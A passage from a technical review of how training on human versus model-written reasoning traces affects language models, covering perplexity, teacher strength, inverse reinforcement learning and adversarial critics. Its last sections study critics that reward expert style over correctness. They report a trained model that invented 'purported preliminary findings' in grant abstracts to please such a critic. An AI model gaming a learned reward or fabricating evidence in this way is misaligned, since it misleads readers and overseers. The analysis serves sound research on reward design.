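A language model did the scoring, and a good summary needs more than coverage. Still, this result suggests that expert writing may not be the safe choice where no program can check the answer. Mendes and colleagues also had no success training directly on olympiad solutions, as the section on rewriting describes.

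### Four possible causes

Human and model-written traces differ in several ways at once. The main candidates for what makes the difference in training are:

- **closeness:** how probable the text is under the policy, which researchers estimate from its perplexity or from the loss at the start of training (the logarithm of perplexity);
- **teacher strength:** how good the author is at solving the problems;
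- **search behaviour:** how often the trace tries a new idea, checks a result or turns back;
- **step size:** how much reasoning each written step leaves the reader to supply.

Closeness has received the most attention, partly because it is easy to compute. In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-2B's starting loss on MATH was 0.86 with human traces and about 0.57 with model traces, whether or not the model traces ended in the right answer.

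### The case for closeness

A plausible mechanism is that when a solution is so different from what the model would write itself that the model can only copy it, training on it may teach little else. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) trained models on the human solutions in GSM8K and MATH and tracked each training problem over time. On some problems, the model first reached the right answer in its own way and later began to reproduce the given solution. On others, it went straight from wrong answers to copying. The model's average accuracy on the training problems before it began copying explained 88% to 97% of the variation in test accuracy across training runs.

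But Kang and colleagues varied the learning rate, the number of passes and the amount of data, not who wrote the solutions. They found that copying without understanding predicts poor test scores, but they didn't test whether human solutions cause more of it than model-written ones.

Elaraby and colleagues provide a better test, because their two teachers were about equally good at the task. GPT-5-mini scored 0.742 on the test opinions and Qwen3-14B scored 0.738. Every student still learned more from Qwen3-14B, which is from the same model family as the students, so teacher strength can't explain the gap. Elaraby and colleagues think the teacher's closeness to the students partly explains it, although two models from different developers differ in other ways too.

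Two further papers support training on text that the student could have written. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that traces by the student itself worked better than traces by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that R1's traces force the student to learn a new style and a new skill at once. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) starts from the point where a student's solution goes wrong and chooses the correction whose first steps the student is most likely to reproduce. This method gave the best average accuracy on both models in the study, and removing the selection step made the results worse.

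### Where perplexity and results come apart

Chandra and colleagues' own mixtures show that closeness isn't enough. Across sets ranging from entirely correct to entirely flawed traces, the starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59, while accuracy ranged from 23% down to 8%. One model wrote all the traces, which helps separate the effect of soundness from that of closeness.

Their paraphrasing test instead kept the steps and changed the wording, by having Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions in its own style. With the rewritten solutions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 30% to 37%. The 9B model's score was higher than with any of the model-written sets, which suggests that the human solutions had better content. In programming, the rewriting model had to preserve the exact logic of working code, and scores still rose from 22% to 28% for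 Gemma-2-2B, from 40% to 45% for Llama and from 28% to 46% for Qwen. Because the logic stayed the same, Qwen's 18-point gain can't come from better reasoning in the programs.

It is much less clear that closeness produced these gains. Paraphrasing lowered the perplexity of the MATH solutions only from 3.996 to 3.873. On the logarithmic scale of the losses that is a drop of about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the 0.29 that separates the human traces from the right-answer model traces. Yet it brought Gemma-2-2B half of the six-point gain in accuracy. (The comparison is rough, because a perplexity of 3.996 corresponds to a loss of 1.39 and not 0.86, so the researchers can't have measured both figures in the same way.)

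In the MATH example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase ends with the standard answer phrase requested in the test prompt, while the human original has no such line. If that is typical, some of the gain from the rewriting may come simply from learning how to present an answer. How much would depend on how strictly the grading program enforced the format.

The same mismatch appears in a very different task. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, Zhao and Yan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to judge whether one event in a text caused another. Small models label almost every pair of events as causal. Zhao and Yan measured this bias as accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs. Before training, the difference was 84.6 points.

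They then had the student rewrite the training traces in its own words. This cut the remaining bias from 30.6 to 24.4 points for one set of traces but raised it from 34.7 to 42.8 for another. Zhao and Yan conclude that rewriting helps only when it doesn't raise perplexity. But perplexity fell only from 3.43 to 3.42 in the first case and rose only from 2.35 to 2.36 in the second. A change of 0.01 is very unlikely to have caused swings of six to eight points. Rewriting probably changed something else that has little effect on perplexity.

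### Too familiar and too strange

A text that the student would have written anyway has nothing to teach it, so the best distance is presumably not zero. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested this on a larger scale. Eleven teacher models solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers trained five students on each teacher's traces. They measured surprisal, which is the negative log-probability of a token, averaged over the trace. These are the results for six teachers of Qwen2.5-7B, from the most familiar traces to the least:

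| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Average surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0% | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3% | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5% | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3% | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1% | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4% | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7% |

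The best traces lie in the middle. To capture this, Yang and colleagues also looked at each token's rank, which is 1 for the token the student finds most probable, 2 for the next, and so on. Their measure divides the sum of a trace's ranks by the sum of its surprisals, and a lower ratio is better. Three single tokens show what it favours:

- Probability 0.9, rank 1: surprisal 0.11, ratio 9.5. The student already expects this token.
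- Probability 0.1, rank 2: surprisal 2.3, ratio 0.9. The token is improbable, but it is the student's second choice.
- Probability 0.01, rank 30: surprisal 4.6, ratio 6.5. The student would hardly have considered it.

Across the eleven teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with the students' results averaged 0.86, the strongest of any measure the researchers tried. A trace may therefore be usefully close to a student when it contains steps that the student gives some probability but seldom generates. However, all eleven teachers were models, and nobody has reported whether the ratio also ranks human solutions correctly.

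A more basic defect of average perplexity is that students can generalize worse from the traces they fit more closely. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on the same roughly half a million mathematics problems, keeping only traces with correct answers. All four students fitted the R1 traces much more closely, with a final training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 against about 0.6 for gpt-oss, but did better on new problems after training on the gpt-oss traces. The advantage was about five points for three students and 21 points for Llama-3.1-8B (50.5% against 29.5%).

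The loss on R1's traces was low largely because they contained so much routine calculation. After training, about three quarters of R1's tokens had a loss near zero, because they belonged to calculation that any model could continue. Losses were high on the words that direct an argument, and they were similar for the two models, at 1.5 for R1 (on words such as "perhaps" and "another") and 1.8 for gpt-oss (on words such as "thus" and "yields"). An average over all tokens therefore depends heavily on how much routine material a trace contains. A terse human proof with little routine material would have a high average loss even if its key steps were no harder to predict than another author's.

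### Why gpt-oss traces helped some students and harmed others

Other experiments with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher had the opposite result. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B reached 28.1% with traces by DeepSeek-R1 and only 15.2% with traces by gpt-oss-120b. Motif Technologies' *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that its model had a baseline score of 51.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Adding traces by seed-oss-36b raised the score to 63.7%, while adding traces by gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 33.9%. Motif Technologies attributes the drop to a mismatch between the teacher's way of reasoning and the student's, but does not measure the mismatch.

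The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement about mathematics. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 problems, and Li and colleagues used about a hundred times as many. An unfamiliar way of reasoning could take many examples to learn and still work better once the student has learned it. With too few examples, the student would lose its old way of reasoning before it had learned the new one. Before this training, Motif's student also followed instructions and solved problems in a settled way, so it had more existing skill to lose than the untuned base models in the other two studies. These are guesses, since no one has varied the amount of data while holding the teachers, problems and students fixed.

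If the guess about quantity is right, human demonstrations are at a disadvantage. Expert traces come in sets of hundreds or a few thousand, like the solutions that Mendes and colleagues collected, and unfamiliar text has done worst at that scale.

### Teacher strength

A stronger problem solver is not reliably a better teacher. The strongest of Yang and colleagues' eleven teachers, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking, solved 92.3% of the test problems but was not the best teacher for any of the five students. A related model with 4 billion parameters was the best teacher for two of them. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports a more extreme case among agents that use a command line. The researchers trained the same students on 8,100 successful runs from each teacher, all from a common set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of any teacher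 but its runs were the worst training data, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the fewest and produced the best students.

A stronger teacher does seem to help when the alternative is training a weak student on its own traces. Gemma-2-2B reached 19% on MATH after training on its own right-answer traces and 23% after training on those of Gemma-2-27B. Similarity to the student's usual writing can't explain the difference, because its own traces must have been at least as similar. The amount of data might explain it, because the small model had solved only 1,295 of the training problems and the large one 5,809. Llama-3.1-8B, which had solved 3,497, did about equally well with its own traces (23%) and Gemma-2-27B's (22%).

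These results also weaken the argument that the best mathematicians or lawyers must write the best training text. Experts are more likely to write sound steps, but a student model can't necessarily learn from them.

### Search behaviour

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between their two teachers to how each one searches. They had a language model label every step in a sample of traces. In R1's traces, 33% of steps proposed a new idea and 62% continued an existing one, compared with 22% and 75% for gpt-oss. R1 also tended to propose one idea after another without following up on any of them, and students trained on its traces learned to do the same.

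The researchers used only R1's traces to separate the effect of this behaviour from other differences between the two teachers. They ranked the traces by the share of steps containing words like "perhaps" or "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% on five benchmarks after training on the full set, 59.6% after training on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2% after training on the half with the most. Removing the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered accuracy to 54.5%, so the gain didn't come from discarding long texts. The design doesn't rule out that traces with fewer of these steps belong to somewhat different problems, but it is still the best evidence that search behaviour itself affects accuracy.

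Du and colleagues' results show that too little search is also bad. The student learned less from thousands of traces by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from its own family, than from 50 traces by QwQ, even though the Qwen2.5 traces ended in right answers. When the researchers had a model insert self-checks and failed attempts into these traces, accuracy stayed between 11% and 12.4%. Inserted doubts evidently don't work like real ones, perhaps because nothing later in the solution depends on them.

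If a moderate amount of purposeful search is best, neither a polished human solution nor a raw recording of someone thinking is ideal as it stands. The volunteers' solutions included obstacles and changes of approach, but these may have been more like inserted ones.

### Step size

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how gaps like those in expert write-ups affect a student. They deleted a random tenth of the steps from every trace and trained students again. Students that learned from gpt-oss traces lost noticeably more accuracy than those that learned from R1 traces, and a few of the R1 students improved on some benchmarks. Gaps therefore seem to do the most damage when each step depends on the one before, as is usual in a written proof. But experts skip the steps that are easiest to fill in, which should hurt less than random deletion.

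Zhao and Yan's traces varied in the opposite direction, towards fuller explanation. Bias fell from 84.6 points to about 60 with traces that averaged 242 tokens, to 35 with traces of 317 tokens, and to 31 with traces of 482 tokens. The longest traces explained the passage most fully and had the highest perplexity, so here fuller explanation mattered more than low perplexity. However, the shortest traces came from a different model than the other two, which could explain much of the first drop.

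The evidence that step size is the main problem with human traces is weak. Du and colleagues' volunteers explained far more than a textbook would, and their solutions still failed. Chandra and colleagues' paraphrases of human programs helped even though they filled no gaps, since the logic had to stay the same. Wording and presentation must therefore account for part of the trouble with human text. Researchers could measure how much the gaps add by comparing two versions of the same expert solutions, one in which the experts restore the missing steps in their own words and one in which the student rewords the solution without adding anything. None of these studies includes that comparison.

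## Which reward a written solution is evidence for

To infer a reward from behaviour, a developer has to assume something about how rewards produce behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the assumption that many later methods share. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about in a route, and they had GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh drivers covering more than 100,000 miles. They assumed that the probability of a driver taking a path grows exponentially with the path's reward R:

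$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{R(\text{path})}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. One more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely, so drivers can make mistakes, but ones that lose a lot of reward are rare. On taxi trips not used in training, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model based on travel time alone.

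Written solutions fit the assumption less well, because the choice they record is what to show a reader.

### The step between thinking and writing

Let x be a problem, h everything that goes through the expert's mind while solving it, and w the text that the expert then writes for an audience. The probability of a text is

$$p(w \mid x) = \sum_h p(h \mid x)\; p(w \mid h, x)$$

where p(h | x) describes how experts think and p(w | h, x) describes how they write it up. A developer who applies the maximum-entropy assumption directly to the texts skips the sum and sets p(w | x) proportional to $e^{R(w)}$. Solving for the reward gives R(w) = ln p(w | x) plus a constant. A text's fitted reward is therefore the logarithm of how often experts write it, which makes it a reward for exposition. It would also be a reward for thinking if experts wrote down whatever they thought, but the psychological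 evidence is that they don't.

An invented example shows how much can go wrong. Suppose experts respond to a problem with one of three texts:

| Text | Share of experts | Fitted reward, relative to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Polished, sound proof | 90% | ln 90 = 4.50 |
| Polished proof with a hidden gap | 9% | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| Sound search with a corrected dead end | 1% | 0 |

The gapped proof's reward is 2.20 higher than the sound search's. This affects training even though the polished, sound proof has the highest reward, because reinforcement learning compares the model's own attempts. If a model can't yet write the polished, sound proof and produces one gapped proof and one sound search, their average reward is 1.10, and training favours the gapped proof. Real searches would have even lower fitted rewards, because a search can take many more forms than a polished proof and the 1% would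 be spread over many texts.

Now suppose the texts are write-ups. In this example, also invented, 81% of the experts hit a dead end and corrected it, 10% saw a sound route at once, and 9% reasoned with a gap that they never noticed. Most of the first group, 80% of all the experts, delete the dead end before showing anyone. The mix of texts is the same as before, with 90% polished and sound (10% + 80%), 9% gapped, and 1% showing the search. But a reward fitted to the thinking scores the sound search higher than the gapped reasoning by ln(81/9) = 2.20, the same margin as before in the opposite direction.

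Which analysis is right depends on p(w | h, x), which a developer can't infer from finished solutions alone. If nobody edits, the first ranking stands. If the nine experts with gapped proofs had the missing argument in mind and left it for the reader to supply, their texts aren't evidence of flawed thinking.

Even if the editing is modeled correctly, a reward fitted to thoughts would partly measure which thoughts come easily. The direct route gets a lower reward than the search, by ln(81/10) = 2.09, although any of these experts would presumably have been glad to see the direct route at once. They searched because the problem was hard. The maximum-entropy assumption suits a driver who can take any road on the map, but an expert can't simply choose to have the right idea first.

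### Dividing the credit among steps

Many different sets of step scores would fit transcripts of expert thinking equally well, even if a developer had unlimited, unedited transcripts. This follows from a general result about rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

Take any function Φ, a "potential", that gives a number to every state. For a trace, the state is the problem plus the text so far. To the score of every step, add Φ(next state) − Φ(state). Along a whole trace the additions cancel, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). All attempts at a problem start in the same state, so if the potential is zero at every end, the total of every trace shifts by the same amount and the best trace remains the best. (Where later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step, the addition is γΦ(next state) − Φ(state).)

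Here are two three-step attempts at 17 × 6 that share their first and last steps. The original scores are +1 for a sound step and −2 for a false one. The potential is −3 after the first step and zero everywhere else.

| Step | Original score | Addition | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split into 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 | +1 | −3 − 0 = −3 | −2 |
| 2, right version: 60 + 42 | +1 | 0 − (−3) = +3 | +4 |
| 2, wrong version: 60 + 48 | −2 | 0 − (−3) = +3 | +1 |
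| 3. Add the two numbers | +1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | +1 |

The right attempt totals 3 and the wrong one totals 0 under both sets of scores. But the new scores penalize the sound first step and reward the multiplication error. A developer who used them to judge individual steps would change the first step instead of fixing the multiplication.

Fanconi and colleagues want one learned reward to serve several purposes, and for them the harm would be limited. When they train the policy, they average the scores over a trace and give every token the same credit, so moving score from one token to another changes nothing if the average stays the same. The use at risk is finding the first faulty step, which depends entirely on how the total is divided. It is safer to compare alternatives from the same point onwards. After the first step, the right continuation scores 3 more than the wrong one (2 against −1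 originally, 5 against 2 afterwards), and this difference is the same for every choice of potential.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from multiplying rewards by a positive constant, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further knowledge of the environment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the corresponding result for inference, which Kang credits to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar. It states that if the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, two reward functions produce identical behaviour if and only if they differ by a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sequences of fixed length, where the potential after the last step is zero, and shows that rewards can also differ in any way on events to which the expert gives zero probability. Similarly, a finite collection of proofs leaves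 the reward largely undetermined for any step that no expert happened to write, and such steps probably include many of the mistakes typical of language models.

Adversarial IRL, the family of methods that Fanconi and colleagues adapted to text, originally tried to learn the reward and the potential as separate parts. Kang shows how little the data contribute to that separation. Where each action has a fixed result, as in adding a token to a text, a perfectly trained critic recovers the logarithm of the expert's probability for each action and nothing more. SFT fits the same quantity. To get from there to a reward, Kang needs four conditions:

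- the reward depends only on the state;
- each action has a fixed result;
- the states are suitably connected, and the data cover them;
- training reaches its exact equilibrium.

Text meets the second condition, but there is no reason to expect the last from a large model that trains for a limited number of steps. (What an imperfect critic learns, a density ratio between two sources of text, belongs to the next section.)

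### Telling preferences from mistakes

So far we have assumed only that experts tend to do what they value. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumed that the expert behaves optimally, and characterized every reward function that would make a given policy optimal. Even this stronger assumption leaves too many candidates. A reward of zero everywhere always qualifies, since no behaviour can then beat any other, and Ziebart and colleagues call the recovery of exact rewards "ill-posed" for this reason. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the expert's behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the most. The gap that Fanconi and colleagues maximize has the same purpose. Maximizing it rules out the zero reward, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the developer rather than the expert.

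Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They describe a person as a pair: a reward, and a "planner" that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward whatever there is some planner that would produce it. Applied to an expert who skips a step in a proof, three of the explanations that always fit are:

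- The expert wants nothing and writes this text out of fixed habit.
- The expert wants to write exactly these words and succeeds.
- The expert wants the opposite of what the text suggests and always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd pairs, because they are among the simplest when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for an absurd pair needs little beyond the behaviour itself, whereas a program for a realistic pair must also specify which parts of the behaviour are goals and which are errors. They concede that program length depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument is only semi-formal. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help either, because each absurd explanation can be extended to cover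 the new behaviour.

They conclude that developers must add "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply, and note that such assumptions are available because people often agree about who is being irrational. Some are easy to make in mathematics, where nobody believes that mathematicians leave false steps in their proofs because they like them. It is harder to say whether a missing routine step is a lapse or good style. Law is harder still, since an advocate may leave out a strong counterargument on purpose.

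### How wrong the assumed expert can be

No model of an expert will be exactly right, so it matters how much error an inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the three most common models, using two standards. Under the weaker standard, the inferred reward only has to have the same best policies as the true one, while under the stronger it has to rank all policies in the same order.

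| Assumed expert | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Only if the model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational: an action's probability grows exponentially with its long-run value | Guaranteed if the real expert takes the best actions most often | Guaranteed if only the noise level is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy: the expert values reward plus some randomness | Depends on a condition with no simple description | Guaranteed if only the weight on randomness is wrong |

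If an expert chooses a whole text as a single choice, the Boltzmann model is the same as Ziebart and colleagues' formula, so the second row applies to the first version of the 90/9/1 example. If the polished, sound proof, which is the most common text, is also the one that experts value most as exposition, the fitted reward will rank it highest even if the exponential formula is wrong. But the fitted reward may then rank the other two texts in the wrong order, and theirs is the order that matters while the model being trained is still too weak to write the best text.

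Skalse and Abate also found that nearly all models fail if the developer is wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, meaning how each action changes the situation. The expert's situation includes scratch paper, half-remembered theorems and ideas that have not yet come. A developer who treats the text so far as the complete state leaves all of this out, and gets the dynamics wrong by assuming that writing a token only adds it to the page.

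*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or the dynamics are enough to remove any guarantee of an accurate reward. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics to do only a little damage. The inferred reward may still be accurate, because results like these establish only that the inference fails for some possible reward, which need not resemble anything experts care about. Skalse and Abate accept that some of their negative results might disappear if developers knew in advance what family the true reward belonged to.

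### Learning the expert's biases

One could learn the planner from data instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated demonstrators on small grid maps. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Half also acted with random noise. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the researchers already know the true reward on some of the maps.

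They scored each method by how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the results were:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with known rewards on some maps | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
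| Learn the planner with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the planner helped only when something besides the behaviour kept it close to the true planner. Otherwise, the method recovered almost nothing, as one would expect from the theorem.

Shah and colleagues were more cautious about their results than the averages suggest, because the neural network they used in place of the planner was inexact. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact model recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. When the demonstrator's choices included random noise, the same exact model recovered only 8.7%, while the learned planners recovered about 90%. An exact model is therefore better only if developers are confident that it is the right one, and nobody has a model of write-ups that merits such confidence.

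Mistakes can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it, so their path reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows where it is. An abandoned attempt in a recording, which polishing would remove, can similarly reveal what a solver was aiming at, provided the developer knows it was a mistake.

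### Demonstrations by someone who knows the ending

Experts already know how a solution ends when they start writing it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a teacher has information that the student lacks. In the four-door version of one example, the first door opens with a fixed code that the agent doesn't know, and gives 1 point. The other three are unlocked. One of them gives 2 points and the other two take away 2 points each, and the good door changes at random from round to round. A teacher who knows the good door walks straight to it. A student who copies the teacher learns to open an unlocked door at once, but can only pick at random, and loses two thirds of a point per round on average. The student would do better to work out the code, but the teacher never has a reason to demonstrate that.

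Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They proved that whenever several situations look the same to the student, a perfect imitator averages the teacher's actions across them. A reward fitted to the same demonstrations would be no better a guide, because it would give a high score to walking straight to an unlocked door and a low score to trying out codes.

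The one-line solution to the Game of 24 has this defect. It begins with 10 − 4 because the writer already knows that the 6 will be needed. A model that learns from many such lines learns to open with a subtraction without doing the search needed to choose the right one. The comparison is inexact because the four given numbers determine the solutions, so nothing is hidden in principle. The model lacks the result of a computation, and a stronger model, or one that reasons at length before the write-up, can do that computation itself. The gap should therefore be widest on problems that are hard for the model in question.

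In another of Weihs and colleagues' tasks, students learned better policies from teachers whose view of the environment was closer to their own. This could partly explain why model-written traces often train models better than human solutions do, though nobody has tested it on text. Their remedy, ADVISOR, has the student imitate the teacher where it could in principle have predicted the teacher's action, and use ordinary reinforcement learning elsewhere. It outperformed imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two. But the reinforcement learning requires a reward, which the developer doesn't have without a verifier.

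### What would narrow the choice

The potential is the easiest ambiguity to state and, in economics, the easiest to remove. Kang shows that if the developer knows the reward of one action in every state, the data determine the rewards of all the other actions. In the standard example, a manager decides when to replace bus engines, and the known quantity is the cost of a new engine. Proofs have no obvious action whose reward is known in every state. A writer can stop at any point, but the value of stopping depends on whether the proof is complete. Developers can leave the potential undetermined if they only want to rank whole traces, but to grade steps they need some steps that people have graded.

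Developers could also collect demonstrations on more tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied a setting where an agent acts for a person on a series of tasks, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent does something surprising. For reasoning, this would mean asking experts to respond to a model's failed attempts, which would supply evidence about mistakes that experts don't make themselves. Adding problems alone helps less than one might expect, because each new problem has its own states, and so its own free choice of potential, unless the developer requires the reward to work the same way across problems.

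Experts can also say which parts of a solution matter. *Masked IRL* (2025), a robotics paper, notes that many rewards explain the same demonstration and that a learned reward may depend on an accidental feature of it. The method uses spoken or written instructions to identify the relevant features. An expert could likewise mark which lines of a solution are essential to the argument and which are there for the reader's convenience. Those marks would be a normative assumption, and the expert is the person best placed to make it.

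Fanconi and colleagues add labels that require no further work from the expert. They count a policy trace as good if its answer matches the expert's, and they include deliberately corrupted expert traces among the bad ones. In the 90/9/1 example, both additions would help, because the model's own successful searches would count as good and polished proofs with errors would count as bad. However, as they acknowledge, a matching answer can also come from unsound reasoning.

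None of this shows how experts turn thinking into text, which takes recordings paired with write-ups. A developer wouldn't need many pairs. If 80 of every 90 polished proofs began as searches, a random sample of 100 with matching recordings would estimate that share to within about six percentage points. Developers could start with problems that a program can check, where they know which reasoning succeeded, and then apply the resulting model of p(w | h, x) to problems without a verifier. Shah and colleagues' better results relied on a similar plan, and on the assumption that the demonstrator behaves the same way in both settings. A mathematician writing for students and a lawyer writing for a judge probably cut different things, so the recordings would have to come from the profession, and probably the kind of document, that the developer wants the model to learn.

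## How a critic can reward the expert's style instead of sound reasoning

The fitted reward in the last section depended only on how often experts write a text. A critic's reward also depends on how often the policy writes it, because the critic learns by comparing expert texts with policy texts. In the simplest design, the critic estimates the probability that a text came from the expert rather than the policy. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic like this on answers by GPT-5-Chat and by a smaller student model, and uses its score as the student's reward. The student is meant to write like GPT-5-Chat, so it does little harm if the critic picks up on style, but it matters more to a developer who wants sound reasoning.

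### What a perfect critic learns

Suppose the critic sees equal numbers of expert and policy traces. Let D be the probability it gives to a trace y having come from the expert. Training raises log D on expert traces and log(1 − D) on policy traces. If experts write y with probability $p_E(y)$ and the policy writes it with probability $\pi(y)$, the part of the training objective that concerns y is

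$$p_E(y)\,\log D + \pi(y)\,\log(1 - D)$$

This is largest when $p_E(y)/D = \pi(y)/(1-D)$, which gives $D = p_E(y)/(p_E(y)+\pi(y))$. The log-odds are then

$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = \log p_E(y) - \log \pi(y)$$

Many methods use these log-odds as the reward. The reward is high for text that experts write more often than the policy does, whether the difference is in style or in reasoning. Text that both write equally often gets zero reward, regardless of its quality.

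*Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) explains that a policy that maximizes this reward moves towards the expert's whole distribution of texts. A policy that matched this distribution would make the expert's mistakes only as often as the expert does. But a perfect critic would then score every text zero, so it would be no use for choosing among answers or finding errors. A learned reward is worth keeping only if training stops before the policy matches the expert, and what it rewards then depends on which differences remain between their texts.

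The comparison texts matter as much as the expert's. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same formula for critics that compare two answers to one prompt. In its example, a teacher writes type A answers 80% of the time and type B answers 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. The reward for A exceeds the reward for B by ln 16 ≈ 2.77. If half of the student answers shown to the critic come instead from earlier versions of the student, which wrote A and B equally often, the gap shrinks to 2.01, even though the teacher hasn't changed. Developers can therefore influence what a critic rewards by choosing the comparison texts.

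### A wrong trace that beats a correct one

Here is an invented example. A certain notation habit appears in 40% of human traces and 1% of the model's. An arithmetic error appears in 1% of human traces and 10% of the model's. If the two features are independent, their contributions to the log-odds simply add up:

| Trace | From the habit | From the arithmetic | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the habit | ln(0.40/0.01) = +3.69 | ln(0.99/0.90) = +0.10 | +3.78 |
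| Wrong, with the habit | +3.69 | ln(0.01/0.10) = −2.30 | +1.39 |
| Correct, without the habit | ln(0.60/0.99) = −0.50 | +0.10 | −0.41 |
| Wrong, without the habit | −0.50 | −2.30 | −2.80 |

The rewards come from unrounded figures. The wrong trace with the habit scores 1.79 more than the correct trace without it. The critic has made no mistake, since the habit is better evidence of a human author than correctness is. Correctness is weak evidence because 90% of the model's traces are also correct, and it gets weaker as the model improves. If the model made errors in only 2% of its traces, an error would lower the reward by 0.69 instead of 2.30.

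The damage depends on what the policy already writes. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a habit that appears in none of them doesn't affect the comparison. If a habit appears in 1% of attempts and each problem gets eight attempts, about 92% of the groups don't contain it. In those groups, correct attempts score 2.40 higher than wrong ones. In the other 8%, attempts with the habit usually score higher than those without it, and training makes the habit more common. The features to worry about are therefore those the policy shows occasionally and can easily show more often, such as a turn of phrase or a layout.

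In principle, once the policy shows the habit in 40% of its traces, a retrained critic can no longer use the habit to tell the two sources apart and has to rely on the arithmetic. However, human and model writing differ in many small ways, and the critic may learn to use a long series of them before it starts to judge the reasoning.

### Do critics get past style in practice?

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026) presents the best evidence that a critic can learn to reward correctness. Its critic receives only final answers and keeps training alongside the policy. In one task, a version of Countdown, the model writes its expression into a small program. The policy solved 72% of the problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, 88% with a 32-billion-parameter critic, and 86% with a real verifier. The larger critic must have learned a good deal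 about correctness, although it had no labels showing which answers were right.

But the answers in this task are short expressions, and Bou and colleagues point out that such formats leave little room for style. They also trained a model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract side by side mistook the generated one for the real one 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The model's arguments had become more coherent, and some of its hypotheses now rested on "purported preliminary findings", which the model must have made up. In a real abstract, preliminary findings are a sign of a sound plan, but a critic that sees only the text can't tell whether they are real.

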